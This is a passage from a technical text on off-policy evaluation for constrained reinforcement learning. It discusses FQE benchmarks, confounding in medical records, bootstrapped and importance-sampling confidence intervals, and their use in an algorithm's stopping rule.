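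*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) scores value estimation and policy ranking separately. It supplies 10 to 96 policies per task and finds each policy's true value from at least 1,000 runs. The score for estimation is absolute error. The scores for ranking are rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimated order is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance, and regret, which is how far the best of the top-ranked policies falls short of the best policy in the set.

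The benchmark has two groups of tasks. In the first, the data cover a wide range of behaviour, and the policies were learned offline from the same data. In the second, some of the data come from narrow sources such as human demonstrations, and the policies were trained separately online. Algorithm 2 is closer to the first group because it learns its policies from the same log it uses to evaluate them, but a log of careful drivers could be as narrow as the data in the second.

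*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) gives the clearest figures on ranking. Its experiments use a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, a policy chooses among eight combinations of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation. A run lasts at most 20 steps, and the reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies.

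Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies by FQI with different networks, learning rates and numbers of passes. They ranked the policies on a separate log of 10,000 runs and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

| Method | Rank correlation with true values | Estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Spread over almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even for good policies |
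| Learned model of the patient | 0.66 | Near 0 for almost every policy |

The learned model ranked the policies reasonably well but gave almost all of them nearly the same value. If every run ended in survival or death and costs were undiscounted, an estimate of 0 would mean that half the patients die, while a true value of 0.5 would mean that a quarter do. A policy that meets a limit on deaths could therefore appear to break it.

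Tang and Wiens did not report the average error in value, because a user who only wants the best policy does not need it. They add that *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found FQE useful for choosing a policy on several control tasks, and that Fu and colleagues also found it the most consistent method. These results support using FQE estimates to pick a single policy from the mixture, as Le and colleagues suggest, but that policy may still exceed the limit. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that judging how dangerous a policy is to deploy may require an absolute measure of its quality.

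The stopping rule needs FQE to estimate the constraint costs themselves accurately, but for the main cost it needs only the differences between policies to be right. If FQE underestimates every policy's main cost by the same amount, both ends of the gap fall by that amount and the gap does not change. If FQE underestimates all the constraint costs by 0.01 and the mixture still appears to break its limit, the upper value falls by 0.01B, while the lower value falls by only 0.01 times the average multiplier. With B = 10 and an average multiplier of 1, the gap shrinks by 0.09.

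Tang and Wiens also tested ranking policies by the values FQI assigns them during learning, which takes less computation. The rank correlation was below 0.3. FQI's values tend to be too optimistic, which is a reason for Algorithm 2 to run FQE on the new policy in step 4 despite the extra regressions.

### Records without true values

Tang and Wiens wrote for hospitals but used a simulator, because patient records don't contain the true value of an untried treatment policy. They warn that their simulator leaves out much of what makes real records difficult. It has no missing or noisy measurements, its runs are short, and the logging policy chose treatments at random, unlike clinicians. When they used a log from a nearly optimal policy that explored less, the regret rose slightly.

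On real records, a user can still apply FQE to the logging policy and compare the estimate with the average recorded cost, run FQE on two halves of the log and compare the results, or compare FQE with a different estimator. A large disagreement in any of these checks reveals a problem. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the errors that matter most can affect both sides of the comparison equally.

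Human decisions create this kind of error because, as Voloshin and colleagues point out, people often act on information that the log does not contain. Suppose half the patients with a certain record are severely ill, and doctors see this at the bedside but do not write it down. A drug lowers the risk of death from 40 to 30 per cent for severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent for mild ones. The doctors give it only to the severe cases.

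| Policy for patients with this record | Deaths estimated from the log | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' own practice | 20% | 20% |
| Never give the drug | 10% | 25% |
| Always give the drug | 30% | 17.5% |

In the log, 30 per cent of treated patients die and 10 per cent of untreated ones do. FQE therefore recommends the worst of the three policies, and with a limit of 15 per cent it would certify that policy as safe. Neither checking FQE against the doctors' own practice nor splitting the log reveals the error, and more records would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

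The only direct check is to run the policy. In the procedure from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the user ranks the policies offline and then tries the best few in the real environment. This is reasonable for a recommendation system, but testing a treatment or driving policy this way exposes people to the risk that the offline certificate was supposed to rule out, so the trial would have to start under close supervision.

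### Bootstrapped intervals for FQE

A single estimate gives no indication of how far it might be from the truth. A statistical interval does, and it can be much narrower than the bound in Theorem 4.2. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, compute one by resampling the log:

1. Run FQE on the log to get the original estimate.
2. Draw runs from the log at random, with replacement, until the new log has as many runs as the old one. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
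3. Run FQE on the new log and subtract the original estimate from the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for instance 100 times. The differences approximate the distribution of FQE's error.
5. Subtract the 95th and 5th percentiles of the differences from the original estimate to get the lower and upper ends of a 90 per cent interval.

For example, suppose FQE estimates a constraint cost of 0.08, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences are −0.03 and 0.02. Subtracting these from the estimate gives an interval from 0.06 to 0.11. The negative percentile sets the upper end because, if resampled estimates tend to fall below the original, the original probably falls below the true cost. With a limit of 0.1, the policy passes if judged by the point estimate but not if judged by the upper end of the interval.

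Step 2 must resample whole runs, because resampling individual transitions destroys the dependence within a run. In Cliff Walking, a grid where an agent must avoid falling off a cliff, Hao and colleagues found that resampling runs closely reproduced the true distribution of FQE's error, while resampling transitions gave an irregular and incorrect distribution.

The proof covers linear functions and runs of a fixed length. It assumes completeness and a log that varies enough to determine every weight in the linear function. As the log grows, the error of FQE and the bootstrapped differences approach the same normal distribution, so the share of 90 per cent intervals that contain the true value approaches 90 per cent. The proof gives no guarantee for a log of any particular size.

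In the Cliff Walking tests, the share of intervals that contained the true value was too low when the log held 10 runs, and moved towards 90 per cent as the log grew. Hao and colleagues recommend the method for logs of more than 50 runs. The intervals were nearly as narrow as those computed from the true error distribution. Linear FQE with 400 features gave similarly good results on Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. There, the bootstrapped intervals were much narrower than those from a finite-sample formula by Duan and Wang.

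Hao and colleagues also tested their method with neural networks on the sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens used, using logs of 100 to 500 runs. They report that it still gave useful joint confidence regions for the values of two policies, although their proof does not cover neural networks.

Most of these tests were favourable in that the logging policy was either the policy under evaluation or a version of it that sometimes acted at random, for instance with probability 0.1. The study by Voloshin and colleagues suggests that evaluation would be much harder if the two policies differed more, as they often do in constrained learning.

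### Events that the log does not contain

The bootstrap can only resample data already in the log. In the combination lock with 5,000 runs and no recorded crash, no resampled log contains a crash either. If FQE's table starts at zero, the interval runs from 0 to 0, although the true constraint cost is 0.36. In Amortila and colleagues' two-state problem, FQE returns its arbitrary starting weight on every resampled log, so the interval again has zero width.

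Both examples violate the assumption that the log determines every weight. Rare events can cause the same failure even when the log comes from the policy the user wants to evaluate. Suppose this policy crashes in 2 per cent of runs, and the log contains 100 runs. The probability that none of them crashed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and in that case the interval is again 0 to 0. A nominal 90 per cent interval therefore contains the true value at most 87 per cent of the time. With 50 runs, the probability of a crash-free log is 36 per cent.

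For a rare event, the number of recorded events matters more than the number of runs. Counting safe runs would be more cautious here than the bootstrap, but it requires runs of the policy itself, which an offline learner does not have.

If the function class is incomplete, meaning it cannot represent the Bellman targets, FQE can settle on a wrong value, and the resampled estimates will cluster around it. In that case, a larger log narrows the interval around the wrong value and may exclude the true one. The interval also comes from only one choice of network and number of passes, so it does not account for variation between settings.

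### Bounds from importance sampling

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to get an upper limit without regression, by combining importance sampling with the empirical Bernstein inequality. Hao and colleagues compare their intervals with this older method.

Here importance sampling weights the total cost of each logged run and averages the results, and the inequality adds a margin. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost is at most

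M + √( 2S² ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of runs, M and S² are the mean and variance of the weighted costs, and b is the largest weighted cost that could occur. This holds for any n and needs neither completeness nor a function class.

The last term accounts for runs that the log happens to lack. In the combination lock, no logged run has a positive weighted cost, so M and S² are zero. But a run that moved right 20 times would have a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. With 5,000 runs, δ = 0.05 and a maximum cost of 1, the upper limit is about 1,800. This is too high to be useful, but it does not lead us to certify a dangerous policy.

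The limit is useful when the new policy stays close to the logging policy. Suppose runs last ten steps and the logging policy takes the new policy's action 95 per cent of the time at each step. Then no weight can exceed 1.67. If none of the 5,000 runs that match the new policy ends in a crash, the upper limit is about 0.003.

| | Bootstrapped FQE | Importance-sampling bound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Guarantee holds only in the limit | Guarantee holds for any number |
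| Function class | Linear and complete | None needed |
| Probabilities of the logged actions | Not needed | Needed |
| When few logged runs resemble the new policy | Can be far too narrow | Too wide to be useful |

Importance sampling requires that the runs be independent and that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy takes. With hospital records, nobody knows how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment, so the user has to estimate it, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Hao and colleagues found the importance-sampling intervals much wider than the bootstrapped ones, even when the log came from the policy under evaluation.

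### Putting an upper limit into the test

The most direct use of an interval is in the safety check, where its upper end replaces Ĝ(π̄) + e. To include intervals in the stopping rule as well, the user replaces each estimate by the end of its interval that makes the gap larger:

gap limit = C⁺(π̄) + B · max(0, G₁⁺(π̄) − τ₁, …, G_m⁺(π̄) − τ_m) − L⁻(π̃, λ̄).

A plus sign marks an upper limit and a minus sign a lower limit. If all m + 2 limits hold, the true gap is at most the gap limit plus f, the amount by which FQI's policy π̃ falls short of the best response. No interval for FQE can account for f, because f depends on policies that FQI did not find.

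In the earlier mixture, which plays A a quarter of the time, FQE underestimated A's constraint cost, so the estimated gap was 0.09 when the true gap was 0.15. Suppose the upper confidence limits are 0.01 above the estimate for the main cost and 0.02 above the estimate for the constraint cost, and the lower confidence limit for the Lagrangian of π̃ is 0.05 below its estimate.

| | Estimate | Limit used in the test | True value |
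|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost of the mixture | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.425 |
| Constraint cost of the mixture | 0.1025 | 0.1225 | 0.1125 |
| Upper value | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Lower value | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

With ω = 0.1, the algorithm now correctly continues. The gap limit is much smaller than the worst-case figure of 0.97 from the same example.

But the algorithm may never pass this version of the test. Suppose all the estimates are exact and the algorithm has found the best permitted mixture, with a cost of 0.44 and a constraint cost of exactly 0.1. The constraint cost's upper limit of 0.12 adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 to the upper value, which brings the gap limit to 0.26. More rounds cannot reduce the gap limit, because only more data would narrow the intervals.

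A stricter limit during learning again solves the problem. If the multiplier update uses a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.1, the mixture plays A only 12 per cent of the time, and its main cost rises by 0.024 to 0.464. Its upper limit of 0.1 for the constraint cost meets the original limit, so the penalty disappears and the gap limit can fall to about 0.084.

The intervals require a lot of computation. Suppose the car-racing algorithm has run for 25 rounds with 90 passes per regression loop, which takes 18,000 regressions. To bootstrap the gap, the user has to evaluate the 25 policies in the mixture and π̃ on each of three costs for every resampled log. With 100 resamples, that is about 700,000 regressions. Using the same resampled log for every policy also captures the correlation between their errors, which Hao and colleagues note is useful for comparing treatments.

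Repeated testing increases the computation further. With four limits in each of 25 rounds, a union bound that keeps the total failure probability at 5 per cent allows each limit only 0.05 per cent. A hundred resamples are too few to estimate such an extreme percentile, and even with 2,000, only one resampled estimate would be expected to lie beyond it. Estimating the standard deviation from 100 resamples and placing each limit 3.3 standard deviations from the estimate takes less computation, but it relies on the errors being close to normal far out in the tail.

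The user can also run the ordinary test first and compute intervals only when it passes, up to a preset number of times. With at most five such checks, each of the 20 limits can have a 0.25 per cent chance of failing. The intervals must still come from held-out data.
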